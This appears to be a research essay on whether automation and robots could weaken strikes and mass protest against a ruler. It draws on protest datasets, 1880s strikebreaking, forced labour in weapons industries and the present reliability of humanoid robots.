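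Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded which group dominated each major protest movement between 1900 and 2006, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, rural labourers or a religious group. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any others, and countries became democratic more often after them than when there was no mass protest. Peasant movements rarely led to democracy. Their journal article, *Who Revolts?* (2019), reports that the result for industrial workers is very robust, while the evidence for the middle class is mixed. The link is stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades.

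The two measures can classify the same campaign differently. If a union federation marches alongside a much larger number of students, Butcher and colleagues would count the campaign as a union campaign, but Dahlum and colleagues would not count it as dominated by workers. Neither measure records workers' jobs in enough detail to separate potash miners from power-station operators, though the strikes in Belarus and Northern Ireland suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

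Dahlum (2023), in *Joining forces*, used data on which of six groups, including peasants, public employees and industrial workers, took part in campaigns from 1900 to 2013. Socially diverse movements were more likely to overthrow authoritarian governments, and their size did not explain this. In El Salvador, a 1932 campaign drew mostly on peasants. Twelve years later, a coalition of workers, public employees, peasants and the middle class overthrew the government.

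### Joining the winning side

A union may join a campaign because the campaign is already winning. *The Pillars of Protest*, a review by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen for Norway's development agency, points out that bystanders are more likely to join movements that look certain to succeed.

Comparing the success rates of campaigns with and without unions could be misleading. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, that 50 are strong, with a 70 percent chance of success, and 50 are weak, with a 30 percent chance. Unions join 40 of the strong campaigns and 10 of the weak ones, but make no difference to any of them. On average, 62 percent of the campaigns with unions will succeed, compared with 38 percent of those without. Someone who saw only these totals would credit the unions with the 24-percentage-point difference.

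Comparing campaigns of similar size removes only part of this error. Size is one sign that a campaign is doing well, but union leaders may also have known that a minister was about to resign or that the army was divided, and no dataset records what they knew. A country with an independent national union may also have a less repressive government to begin with.

Countries with many industrial workers also tend to be richer, more urban and better educated, and any of these could make democracy more likely. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of Dahlum and colleagues' article, describes tests that allow for the possibility that campaigns arise where change is already likely, and the result for industrial workers held. But such tests can only adjust for differences that researchers have measured, directly or through a good substitute.

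Some of the workers' advantage may come from their tactics. Nonviolent campaigns succeed more often, and Dahl and colleagues report that 69 percent of movements dominated by industrial workers were nonviolent, compared with 25 percent of those led by peasants. One study attributed the higher success rate of student movements to their nonviolence. If that were also true of workers, a campaign without them could do as well by staying peaceful, and losing industrial workers to automation would matter less.

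### Strikebreakers in 1880s America

*Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) uses the government agents' records to analyse 4,528 strikes in 17 northeastern and midwestern states between 1881 and 1886. Workers won some or all of their demands in 53 percent of the strikes, which the study counts as success. Employers brought in replacements in about 40 percent.

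The table gives their estimates of how much each circumstance changed the chance of success, after adjusting for factors such as strike length, wages, industry and year.

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A union backed the strike | +14 |
| Fewer than 98 percent of the workforce took part | −8 |
| Fewer than half took part | −11 |
| The employer hired replacements | −33 |
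| The employer hired replacements, New York | −35 |
| The employer hired replacements, Chicago | −21 |

Replacements had a larger effect than any other factor measured, roughly as large as all the measures of workers' solidarity combined. The estimate for unions comes from a model that leaves out replacements, and it shrinks when they are included. Unions made it harder for employers to recruit replacements locally, by about 9 percentage points, but had no effect on replacements from elsewhere.

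Employers chose when to use replacements, which creates the same selection problem as unions choosing which campaigns to join. Replacements would have been easiest to find for simple work, where strikers were probably in a weak position anyway. Isaac and colleagues used wages as a rough measure of skill to allow for this, but their adjustments hardly changed the result. More than two-thirds of strikes that faced replacements failed, so about two-thirds of the others must have succeeded, and the gap in success rates is close to the estimated 33 points. So either the selection was weak or the available measures missed it.

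The records also leave out strikes that never happened. Workers who expected their employer to replace them may have stayed at work, and none of these figures measure the bargaining power they lost.

### Robots as a standing reserve

A ruler with general-purpose robots in storage would have replacements ready before a strike began. According to Isaac and colleagues, employers hire replacements when they cost less than the stoppage and the workers' demands combined. Bringing workers from outside cost about 2.5 times as much as hiring locally. Mining regions saw fewer replacements than the rest of the country, perhaps because taking people to remote sites was expensive. Strikers would lose that protection if robots were kept at the mine.

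Human replacements could also refuse. In 1881 the owners of a foundry in Newark recruited 50 men from New York, who found out on arrival that they were there to break a strike. They refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the journey. Robots wouldn't refuse unless their makers had trained them to.

Replacing the hypothetical fleet's workers would take a reserve of about 1,150 robots. At $100,000 each, they would cost $115 million, about a fifth of one year's loyalty bonuses at $100,000 per worker. The ruler might need fewer robots. Between 1870 and 1900, American employers hired about one replacement for every nine strikers. They hired replacements in 40 percent of strikes. If those strikes were of average size, employers hired about one replacement for every four strikers in them, though some strikers may have gone back to work alongside the replacements.

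If robots had been available in every strike of the 1880s and had reduced strikers' chances as much as human replacements did, the overall success rate would have fallen from 53 percent to about 33 percent. This calculation assumes that the estimated effect of replacements is accurate and that robots could have done the work.

These strikes are a limited guide to strikes against a ruler. They were against firms, and most of the replaced workers ran one workplace among many. Striking grid workers can stop everything at once, including the chargers for the robots. Robots, unlike human strikebreakers, need mechanics, who might also be on strike. An employer could end a strike by granting part of a pay rise, but strikers who want a ruler to leave may have no compromise to offer him.

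In a strike against a firm, the government could protect the replacements or leave them to the crowd. New York's police escorted them through picket lines and beat strikers. In Chicago, the mayor had cultivated support among immigrant workers and appointed police officers who were reluctant to attack strikers, so sympathetic crowds could often turn the replacements away. Isaac and colleagues think this explains why replacements did less damage to strikes in Chicago, although the two cities may have differed in many other ways. A ruler facing a strike against himself would control the police, so his situation would be more like New York's. If he replaced the strikers with robots, crowds could still break the robots, though they couldn't shame them into leaving.

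### Automation and falling industrial employment

If industrial workers are unusually good at bringing about democracy, fewer of them might mean fewer successful campaigns. The trend over time is at least consistent with this. Dahl and colleagues describe an unpublished 2023 paper in which nonviolent campaigns had a positive and significant effect on democracy between 1980 and 2010, but an effect indistinguishable from zero before and after. Dahlum and colleagues found a stronger link for workers in "more recent decades", which end in 2006 and so fall mostly within that period.

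Other changes could explain the decline equally well. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth suggests that recent campaigns have mobilised a smaller share of the population, used a narrower range of tactics and included more violence. Other researchers point to information technology that helps governments remove opposition leaders without provoking a backlash. None of these explanations depends on factory jobs disappearing. To distinguish their effects from those of job losses, researchers would have to compare countries that lost industrial jobs at different times and check whether protests weakened only after the losses.

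*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of the data for such a comparison. The article introduces a dataset of opposition movements from 1789 to 2019, with information on their social composition and ideology. The data cover both the rise of industrial employment and its decline in the richest countries. Combining them with figures on jobs and robots would allow a direct test up to 2019, before drones and AI systems took on much of the work that now concerns people.

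Automation could also change what workers protest for. Finseraas and Nyhus (2024) note in *The political consequences of technological change that benefits low-skilled workers* that less skilled workers who lose out from new technology often turn to the populist right. This finding concerns political preferences, not the ability to strike. Dahl and colleagues also cite a working paper in which recession and unemployment made protests for authoritarian or illiberal causes more likely. Of the campaigns under way in 2014 that were not about territory, 36 percent had such aims. A ruler whose robots put people out of work might therefore gain some supporters among them.

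Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In 1932 the president of the American Economic Association blamed "technological revolutions" and changing occupations for the unions' relative decline (quoted in Nahmias 2021, an MIT working paper). The American Federation of Labor shrank from 5 million members in 1919 to 3 million in 1933. But by 1945 American unions had about 14 million members, many of them in the mass-production industries that had seemed to threaten organised labour.

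### Soldiers and police in the data

Every campaign in these datasets faced human soldiers and police. Dahl and colleagues cite an estimate by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if they cause large-scale defections in the security forces. This must be a ratio of odds, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that campaigns without defections succeed at most about 2 percent of the time. With such defections, a campaign's chance of success would rise from 20 percent (odds of one to four) to 92 percent (odds of 46 to four). Some of that difference probably reflects soldiers abandoning rulers who were about to fall.

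Workers' campaigns may succeed partly because soldiers defect. Dahlum argues that diverse movements are more likely to include people with social ties to the security forces, which makes soldiers less willing to attack them. Nobody has measured how much of the effect of worker participation comes from soldiers refusing orders. If participation raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and half of that came from refusals, the gain would fall to 10 points against machines that obeyed.

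Even if we studied only the campaigns in which soldiers stayed loyal, we could overstate what strikers would achieve against a ruler with reliable machines. Some of those rulers may have made concessions because they feared a mutiny.

No dataset covers a regime whose police and army need no human recruits, because no such regime has existed. Governments that police their people with foreigners are a rough substitute, since foreign recruits have fewer relatives among the protesters. Bahrain employed many foreigners in its police in 2011, when its main union federation called a general strike against a crackdown on protesters. Saudi troops arrived to support the monarchy, the federation ended the strike within about ten days, and the king stayed in power. Foreign police can still quit or demand more money, so even a large sample of such cases would be only partial evidence about an automated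 force.

Researchers could improve the existing data by recording where each government's police and soldiers came from, what the strikers' work supplied to those forces, and how many days the government's stocks of fuel or other supplies would last. They could then compare strikes that threatened the security forces' supplies with strikes that only reduced the government's income.

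## Forced and captive labour in weapons industries

A ruler who can neither replace his support workers nor win them over may try to force them to work. The shah's troops did this at the Abadan refinery in 1978, and the workers responded by slowing down. Coercion is harder to make work in weapons factories, because a fault may stay hidden until the weapon fails. Nazi Germany used forced labour in such factories on the largest scale.

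### Foreign workers in German arms factories

Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, estimates that Germany brought in about 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp prisoners to work during the Second World War, and that at most a fifth came voluntarily. Arms makers relied on these workers more than other employers did. In November 1944 foreigners, Jews and prisoners of war made up 25 percent of the workforce in all industries but 37 percent in armaments, according to archive figures on the website Panzerworld.

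German arms output more than doubled between January 1942 and July 1944, while the number of arms workers rose by only 30 percent. The official figures may overstate the growth in output because they include repaired weapons. Still, the factories became more productive despite using forced labour, at least while Germans held more than three-fifths of the jobs.

Most foreign workers in wartime Germany needed little guarding. In early 1942 the authorities put Soviet civilian workers behind barbed wire and let them out only under escort. Spoerer writes that within months officials saw no need for these measures, because the workers' homes were under German occupation or beyond the front. Many of those who ran away only wanted a better job elsewhere in Germany. The Gestapo sent people who broke the rules to "work education camps" for three to eight weeks, in conditions close to those of a concentration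 camp. It then usually returned them to the same factory, where employers expected the sight of them to frighten the other workers.

Concentration camp prisoners sometimes worked under few guards. *Building to Death* (2009) quotes a record from Hamburg in the summer of 1944 that describes 500 women prisoners, 11 guards and 17 kilometres of barbed wire. Its writer rated the women's productivity above that of the same number of Germans, because they worked longer hours and missed fewer days. This compares output per person, not per hour. If Germans missed a tenth of a 60-hour week and prisoners worked a full 72 hours, prisoners working at three-quarters of the Germans' speed would match their weekly output.

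Firms paid the state 45 to 65 percent of a German worker's wage for each camp prisoner and also had to provide housing. A firm that paid half a German's wage for someone who did less than half a German's work paid more for the same output than if it had hired a German. In a separate paper, *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*, Spoerer concludes that this labour was not generally cheap, given its low productivity.

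Hunger was one reason for the low productivity. At IG Farben's chemical plant near Auschwitz, prisoners saved their strength by working as little as possible, and forcing them all to work harder would have taken far more guards. The company tried rewarding them with camp money, which bought toothpowder and cigarette papers but not food. Output didn't rise as the company had hoped. Chemical firms in the region concluded only in late 1944 that food was what made prisoners work better.

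### Building the V-2

The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, was much more complicated than most of what prisoners made. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production to move underground, and the SS sent prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to enlarge an old mine near Nordhausen. Their camp was called Dora, later Mittelbau. They slept in the tunnels while the blasting went on day and night (Neufeld 2020, *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*). By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they died too.

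Fewer prisoners died once rocket assembly had replaced tunnelling. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* counts 995 deaths over seven months of 1944, or about 140 a month, compared with about 1,000 a month during the tunnelling. Some of the fall was only apparent, because the SS continued to send sick prisoners elsewhere, but the Nazis also wanted to keep semi-skilled assemblers alive. Spoerer found the same in other factories, where production workers took up to several weeks to train and were therefore hard to replace. Prisoners on construction sites, by contrast, survived for only a few months on average. Skill improved the assemblers' chances of survival, but they still couldn't refuse to work.

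Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built about 6,000 V-2 rockets. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 deaths at Dora to the programme, about twice the number of people the rockets killed.

Captured French and Belgian resistance fighters did most of the semi-skilled work on the V-2 rocket, while Polish and Soviet prisoners did the dirtiest and most dangerous jobs. Free and willing German engineers directed them. Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, recommended camp labour in April 1943 after seeing it at an aircraft factory. The University of Alabama in Huntsville reports that he and Wernher von Braun, the rocket's technical director, later asked the SS for more prisoners. The V-2 is therefore evidence of what captives can assemble for a loyal technical staff, and a ruler whose own engineers were unwilling would have a harder problem.

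### Sabotage and faulty weapons

Dora's prisoners had a strong motive for sabotage, since they believed they were building a weapon that could decide the war. Spoerer writes that they founded an international resistance organisation and sabotaged production. He also notes that many rockets missed their targets, but this doesn't establish that sabotage was the cause. Many V-2s broke up in flight during tests in 1944, and engineers reduced the problem by strengthening the body of the rocket, so the design was at least partly at fault. About 1,100 of the roughly 1,400 V-2s Germany fired at England came down there or just offshore. The rest may have failed because of sabotage, hurried work, poor materials or design faults, and nobody can now separate these causes.

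The number of hangings doesn't measure sabotage either. The SS hanged prisoners at Dora whom it accused of sabotage, Neufeld notes, "rightly or wrongly".

A former police official estimated after the war that foreigners committed an average of 6,800 acts of sabotage a year in Germany, or roughly one for every thousand workers. The police attributed almost all of them to personal motives. The figure leaves out acts the police didn't discover, and would also leave out most slow or careless work.

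Hunger and poor training may have harmed production more than deliberate sabotage did. At Gandersheim, a branch of Buchenwald, up to 584 prisoners worked at least 12 hours a day, except on Sundays, for the 186 days the camp existed. They finished one aircraft fuselage, which was returned as unfit for use, according to the local museum, Portal zur Geschichte. If the camp was full the whole time, they worked about 1.1 million hours, though presumably some of those went to other work. German aircraft also got worse when free but unskilled workers joined the assembly lines, so inexperience alone could explain many defects.

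### Soviet prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union used captives who were already experts. In late 1929 its secret police put two imprisoned aircraft designers, Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich, to work on a fighter in a Moscow prison. Their plane, the I-5, first flew the following April. The police used prison design bureaus, which prisoners called *sharashkas*, much more widely in the late 1930s, after mass arrests had sent many scientists and engineers to the camps.

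Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's best-known aircraft designer, worked on the Tu-2 bomber in a prison design bureau. Another prisoner there, Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined Tupolev's team after nearly dying at a gold mine in the far east.

Leonid Kerber, one of Tupolev's engineers, described the prison's clean beds and good food in his memoirs. The prisoners hoped a successful aircraft would free them, and knew they could be sent back to a labour camp if they failed. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. In terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion, their alternative was so bad that the police could get them to work for fairly modest rewards. But many also wanted to help their country against Germany. Unlike Dora's French prisoners,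 who wanted the V-2 to fail, they wanted their aircraft to succeed.

Designs are also easier to check than repairs, because a test pilot can soon tell whether an aircraft flies properly. The police were using up skills that people had acquired while free. In 1938 they shot Ivan Kleymyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had run the country's main rocket institute, and their skills were lost.

Most Soviet arms workers were not prisoners, but from December 1941 the state treated leaving a war factory without permission as desertion, which carried a sentence of five to eight years. Courts convicted hundreds of thousands of people, many in their absence because the police couldn't find them. The factories still outproduced Germany's. The aircraft designer Vladimir Petlyakov died in January 1942 when the Pe-2 bomber taking him to Moscow crashed. He reportedly meant to ask there for the return of skilled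 workers the army had drafted.

### How Alabuga recruits and keeps its workers

Russia's drone factory at Alabuga uses milder methods, on people who applied to go there. It recruits Russian students from the age of 15 or 16 through Alabuga Polytechnic, and young women abroad, mainly in Africa, through Alabuga Start. In 2024 Faragasso and Albright listed 27 countries whose citizens had gone to Alabuga.

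Applicants for Alabuga Start needed only 100 words of Russian or English. The programme offered 60,000 rubles a month (about $670), at least double the average wage in several of their countries, and advertised jobs in "production", catering and hospitality. Nearly all the recruits ended up making drones. Recruiters called the work "composite manufacturing" and gave evasive answers about it. Internally, the company used motorboats as a cover for the Shahed attack drone. Polytechnic advertisements showed students building a different drone, the Albatross M5, which its makers presented as a civilian product. In Uganda, some recruiters were teachers and school administrators who apparently didn't know what the factory made.

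Estimates of how many foreign women went differ. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that more than a thousand had come from Africa and that another thousand would probably follow that year. *Alabuga*, an article on 38 North, a website that studies North Korea, cites an estimate by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime of no more than 1,000 overseas workers. According to the article, recent participants reported earning $300 to $500 a month, well below the advertised wage. In its assessment, the work is not necessarily forced labour, but the recruitment is highly deceptive, and workers face frequent overtime and exposure to dangerous chemicals. South Africa and Botswana have opened investigations.

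Students' contracts require them to repay the cost of tuition, uniforms and accommodation if they leave, Ukrainska Pravda reports. A former medical student told Radio Liberty that Alabuga had charged him almost 100,000 rubles. That is less than a month's pay for the students in Alabuga's advertisements, who say they earn 150,000 rubles, but six months' pay for a first-year intern on the 16,500 rubles a month that Alabuga offered in 2024. The debt is therefore hardest to repay for the newest students, who are also the easiest to replace. Fines also reduce their pay.

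Students also sign a form that lets the administration inspect their phones, partly to stop information that "harms spiritual and moral development", according to a copy obtained by Ukrainska Pravda. The outlet also found an old job advertisement for a psychologist to monitor students' behaviour. A student it calls Ilya says psychologists stand beside the face-recognition gates, stop people for spot checks and carry a questionnaire about patriotism. His account is plausible, but he is one anonymous source, quoted by an outlet from Ukraine, which Alabuga's drones attack.

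Alabuga also tries to make its workers loyal. It holds lectures by military historians, dresses students and foreign recruits in Soviet wartime uniforms for Victory Day, and runs a paintball tournament that re-enacts battles. According to Ukrainska Pravda's sources, hundreds of students enrolled in training to fly drones for the factory's air defence. At least some of the workforce is therefore willing, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it.

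### North Korean workers in Russia

The most widely repeated claim about forced labour at Alabuga concerns North Koreans. The table separates the claims by how well they are supported.

| Claim | Who made it | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Russia received more than 10,000 North Korean workers in 2024 | a South Korean intelligence official | official Russian data |
| Russia hosted more than 17,800 in October 2025 | a Ukrainian intelligence official | none published |
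| Russia planned to employ 12,000 at Alabuga by the end of 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | suitable housing |
| North Korea intended to send 25,000 to Alabuga | the Japanese broadcaster NHK, citing unnamed diplomats | suitable housing, though perhaps for fewer people |

Most of these figures appear in Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025). The housing evidence comes from satellite images. 38 North cites an estimate that Alabuga's prefabricated dormitories could hold up to 13,840 people, close to the Ukrainian figure, and thinks the rooms are too cramped for students. But the dormitories' capacity doesn't establish who lives in them. CSIS's March 2026 study of the site repeats 12,000 as a reported figure and says that the nature and extent of North Korean involvement in drone production remain unknown.

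If the Ukrainian account is right, the North Koreans would work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour. Twelve thousand people working 12 hours a day, six days a week, would supply about 45 million hours a year, enough to build about 45,000 Gerans at 1,000 hours per drone. 38 North estimates that the workers might keep only $50 to $100 a month. Both Russia and North Korea would police them. North Korea would do so because it collects most of their wages and their families usually still live there.

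### North Korean arms plants and Russian convicts

There is little firm evidence about workers in North Korea's own arms plants. In 2024 the UN human rights office published a report on forced labour in the country, based on 183 interviews with people who had left. They said the state assigns people to jobs and can detain those who stay away, but few outsiders have seen how munitions factories enforce this.

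North Korean weapons provide some evidence about the quality of this workforce's output. Ukrainian officials said in early 2024 that about half of the North Korean shells Russia was firing didn't work, and that about half of the North Korean ballistic missiles they had examined had gone off course and exploded in the air. The shells may have been decades old, and the claims come from a country the weapons were being used against. By early 2025, Ukrainian sources were telling Reuters that the missiles had become much more accurate. If so, a workforce with little freedom to leave learned to build a better missile, perhaps with Russian help.

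Russia has also put convicts to work in its arms industry. In November 2022 the prison service announced that 250 would go to Uralvagonzavod, the country's main tank maker, after about a month's training as machine operators, welders and crane drivers. Courts had sentenced them to "forced labour", a lighter punishment than prison, in which convicts live in supervised hostels and earn wages. Neither the factory nor the prison service has published figures for the convicts' output or defects.

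### Supervision, guards and defects

| Case | What the workers did | Main means of control | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, 1943–45 | assembled rockets for free engineers | guards, hunger, hangings | about four-fifths of those fired at England arrived |
| Soviet bureaus | designed aircraft | hope of release, fear of the camps | designs went into mass production |
| Alabuga | laid up fuselages and assembled drones | debts, fines, phone checks, a remote site | drones work well enough for mass attacks |
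| North Korean arms plants | made shells and missiles | compulsory jobs, threat of detention | many early failures, by Ukrainian accounts |

In the factories, managers divided the work into small tasks that a newcomer could learn quickly. Hachtmann's *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (2010) calls the assembly line a "technology of domination". The line sets the pace of work, so a foreman can see where it stops without understanding the whole product. Alabuga likewise kept its foreign recruits on the simplest airframe tasks.

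Repair work is harder to control in this way. A mechanic decides what to inspect, and a fault he ignores on purpose looks the same as one he missed. Repairs are also much of the work of keeping the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 machines in service. Coercion would therefore work best for building drones, the work a government could most easily finish in advance by stockpiling them.

Workers kept in one place need few guards. At Hamburg's ratio of 11 guards to 500 prisoners, the fleet's 5,600 workers would need about 120. Repair crews who travel need more. If the 6,000 technicians who maintain a million street cameras worked in pairs, with one guard per pair, the ruler would need 3,000 guards on duty. He might do without guards if the technicians had nowhere to run, as Germany did with its Soviet civilian workers, but in their own country they would have friends to hide them.

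How much poor work matters depends on the equipment. If free workers' drones fail 5 percent of the time and captives' drones fail 20 percent, the ruler needs 19 percent more drones to get the same number of working ones. Russia, which expects to lose every Geran it launches, could accept that. A patrol drone that crashes into a street because of a bad connector does its owner more harm than a failed Geran, and one bad repair to a data centre's power supply could stop every camera that depends on it.

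### Cameras and AI supervision

Cameras could make unwilling workers easier to supervise if software can recognise bad work. Researchers have tested electronic monitoring mainly on ordinary employees, with mixed results:

- Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Theft by staff fell by about 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent.
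- Ethan Bernstein ran an experiment at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. Workers had been hiding their own faster methods from managers. When he hung curtains around some production lines, output there rose by 10 to 15 percent.
- A study of hand-washing in 42 American hospitals found that staff washed more often when electronic badges tracked them. After the tracking ended, they washed less than before it began.
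- Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. Monitoring didn't improve performance on average, and it slightly increased stress.

All of these people could quit, and none had a reason to want the restaurant or the hospital to fail, so the studies provide little direct evidence about how a captive mechanic would behave. They do suggest that monitoring works when the software can recognise something specific, such as a missing payment. Monitoring may also discourage workers from using what they know, which would do harm in a job that depends on tacit knowledge. The hospital result is a warning for a ruler whose cameras could fail in a power cut.

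Software can check more than a foreman can. It can compare each movement with a correct example, and an electronic wrench can record how tightly a worker turned each bolt. If the software catches a deliberately bad joint one time in ten, a worker who makes 20 of them has only about a 12 percent chance of escaping notice, so regular sabotage becomes dangerous. But a worker who waits and spoils a single joint when it would do the most damage still has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed.

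The software would also have to tell sabotage from error. If workers make 10,000 joints a day, and 100 are bad by accident and one on purpose, a ruler who punishes every bad joint punishes 100 accidents for each act of sabotage. The SS accepted this injustice at Dora. A ruler who did the same to technicians he had spent years training would lose many of them, and the rest might hide their mistakes, letting faulty machines go into service.

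Outsiders know about surveillance of loyalty and movement at Alabuga, through phones, gates and questionnaires, but little about how the plant checks the work. Even if a camera recognised every bad joint, someone would have to repair them, and that person might be unwilling too.

### Captives in a chip factory or a control room

None of these captive workforces ran a chip factory or a national grid. The closest case is Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russian troops detained its director in the autumn of 2022, and Russia's nuclear company pressed the staff to sign contracts with it. By early 2024 some 4,500 people were on the Russian payroll, about two-fifths of the pre-war number. That was enough to keep the shut reactors cool. The case is evidence only about looking after a shut plant, because the fighting nearby and the loss of the plant's reservoir would have made a restart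 difficult even with a willing staff.

Sabotage might be easier to detect in a chip factory than it was at Dora, because software already records what each machine does to each wafer. But small lapses would do more damage, because errors add up over more than a thousand steps. The engineers who could trace these errors would be among the people the ruler was forcing to work.

A single wrong switch in a grid control room can black out a region, so the ruler can't inspect the work afterwards and throw away the failures. He could seat a loyal operator beside each unwilling one, but that would take about five loyal people for every post, enough to run the control room without the unwilling operators.

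## How far robots can build and repair robots today

Factories already use millions of industrial robots, and the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new ones in China in 2024. But most industrial robots can't take over a mechanic's job. Epoch AI excluded the large majority of those in use from its 2026 review of what robots can do on their own, because they follow scripts or people operate them remotely.

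Doing a mechanic's job would require a general-purpose robot. Many companies trying to build one have chosen a humanoid design, with a torso, arms and either legs or wheels.

### Who buys humanoids

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Two Chinese industry bodies gave higher figures (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026; Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026) than the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) and Smart Analytics Global (cited in WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

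| Who counted | What they counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | all makers | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | all makers | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 | | |
| Committee of 100 | Chinese makers | over 40,000 | | |

El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes a dispute between the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree over whether a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid, which may explain some of the disagreement. American makers sell far fewer humanoids. Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

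Few of these machines do factory work. By Counterpoint's count, 33.6 percent went to entertainment and 27 percent to research and collecting data for training other robots. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent, together about 3,900 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70 percent, but that category might include robots hired to dance in shopping centres. Chinese regulators have also asked whether sales to state-backed projects reflect real demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

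The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The company's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500. A robot ready for factory work costs more. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study that puts a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000. At the top of that range, the 1,150 robots that could replace the hypothetical fleet's 5,600 workers would cost about $265 million.

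### Work in real factories

In the best-documented trial, a Figure 02 robot made by the American company Figure AI worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. Its only task was loading sheet-metal parts, and it loaded 90,000 of them in a little over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. A full-time employee would have worked about 1,650 hours in that time. If robots worked only as many hours as this one, replacing the hypothetical fleet's workers would take about 7,300 robots, even at human speed. BMW's shift pattern may explain the low hours, since the robot was on trial.

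Its successor, the Figure 03, now moves parts from boxes to trolleys at the same plant. In June 2026 Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice president in charge of logistics there, told reporters that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

The customer's account matters because makers have exaggerated. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed to have a "fleet" of robots at work. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had only practised during off-hours.

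| Robot | Task | Claimed result | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's humanoid | loading nuts in its car factory, March 2026 | 90.2% success over three hours | the maker, which owns the factory |
| Xiaomi's humanoid | the same task, July 2026 | 98%, against about 99% for people | the maker, which owns the factory |
| Xiaomi's humanoid | sorting flexible panels and folding containers | about 90% | the maker, which owns the factory |
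| AgiBot's robots | inspecting and moving parts in Nanchang | 99.99% of more than 60,000 tasks | the maker |

Xiaomi's robot has a failure rate one percentage point higher than a person's, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At 76 seconds a cycle, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles, so the robot would fail almost eight times and a person almost four. Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how often someone had to step in or how often the robot needed repair.

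AgiBot's result is consistent with about six failures in 60,000 tasks. Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site, describes the run as both a six-day shift and 64 hours of continuous work. Sixty-four hours over six days is less than 11 hours a day, which would leave every night free for maintenance.

Scores on unfamiliar tasks are much lower. In late 2025 Stanford researchers ran the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in 50 simulated household tasks. The winners scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Models have improved since then, but a repair robot would face the same kind of problem while handling real parts that can break.

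### Running time and breakdowns

Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, and Figure says its Figure 03 runs for about five. Charging needn't require people, as UBTech, another Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes.

Wear is harder to deal with. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure its Optimus humanoid didn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A month of round-the-clock work is about 720 hours, far longer than the 6 to 20 hours between failures that Carlson and Murphy found in the field robots of 2005.

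Robot makers rarely publish comparable figures. Adcock announced in October 2026 that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps while attached to a power cable, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas* (2026). Even if nothing broke, one run of 216 hours is little evidence of reliability. A robot that fails at random, on average every 72 hours, still has about a 5 percent chance (e^−3) of running that long without a failure. Walking on a treadmill also doesn't test the hands.

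The time between failures determines how many mechanics the robots need. The 1,150 robots in the hypothetical case would run about 10 million hours a year. Suppose each breakdown takes a person eight hours to fix:

| Average time between breakdowns | Mechanics needed |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | about 2,200 |
| 72 hours | about 620 |
| 720 hours | about 62 |

At 720 hours, each mechanic would keep running the robots that had replaced 90 people.

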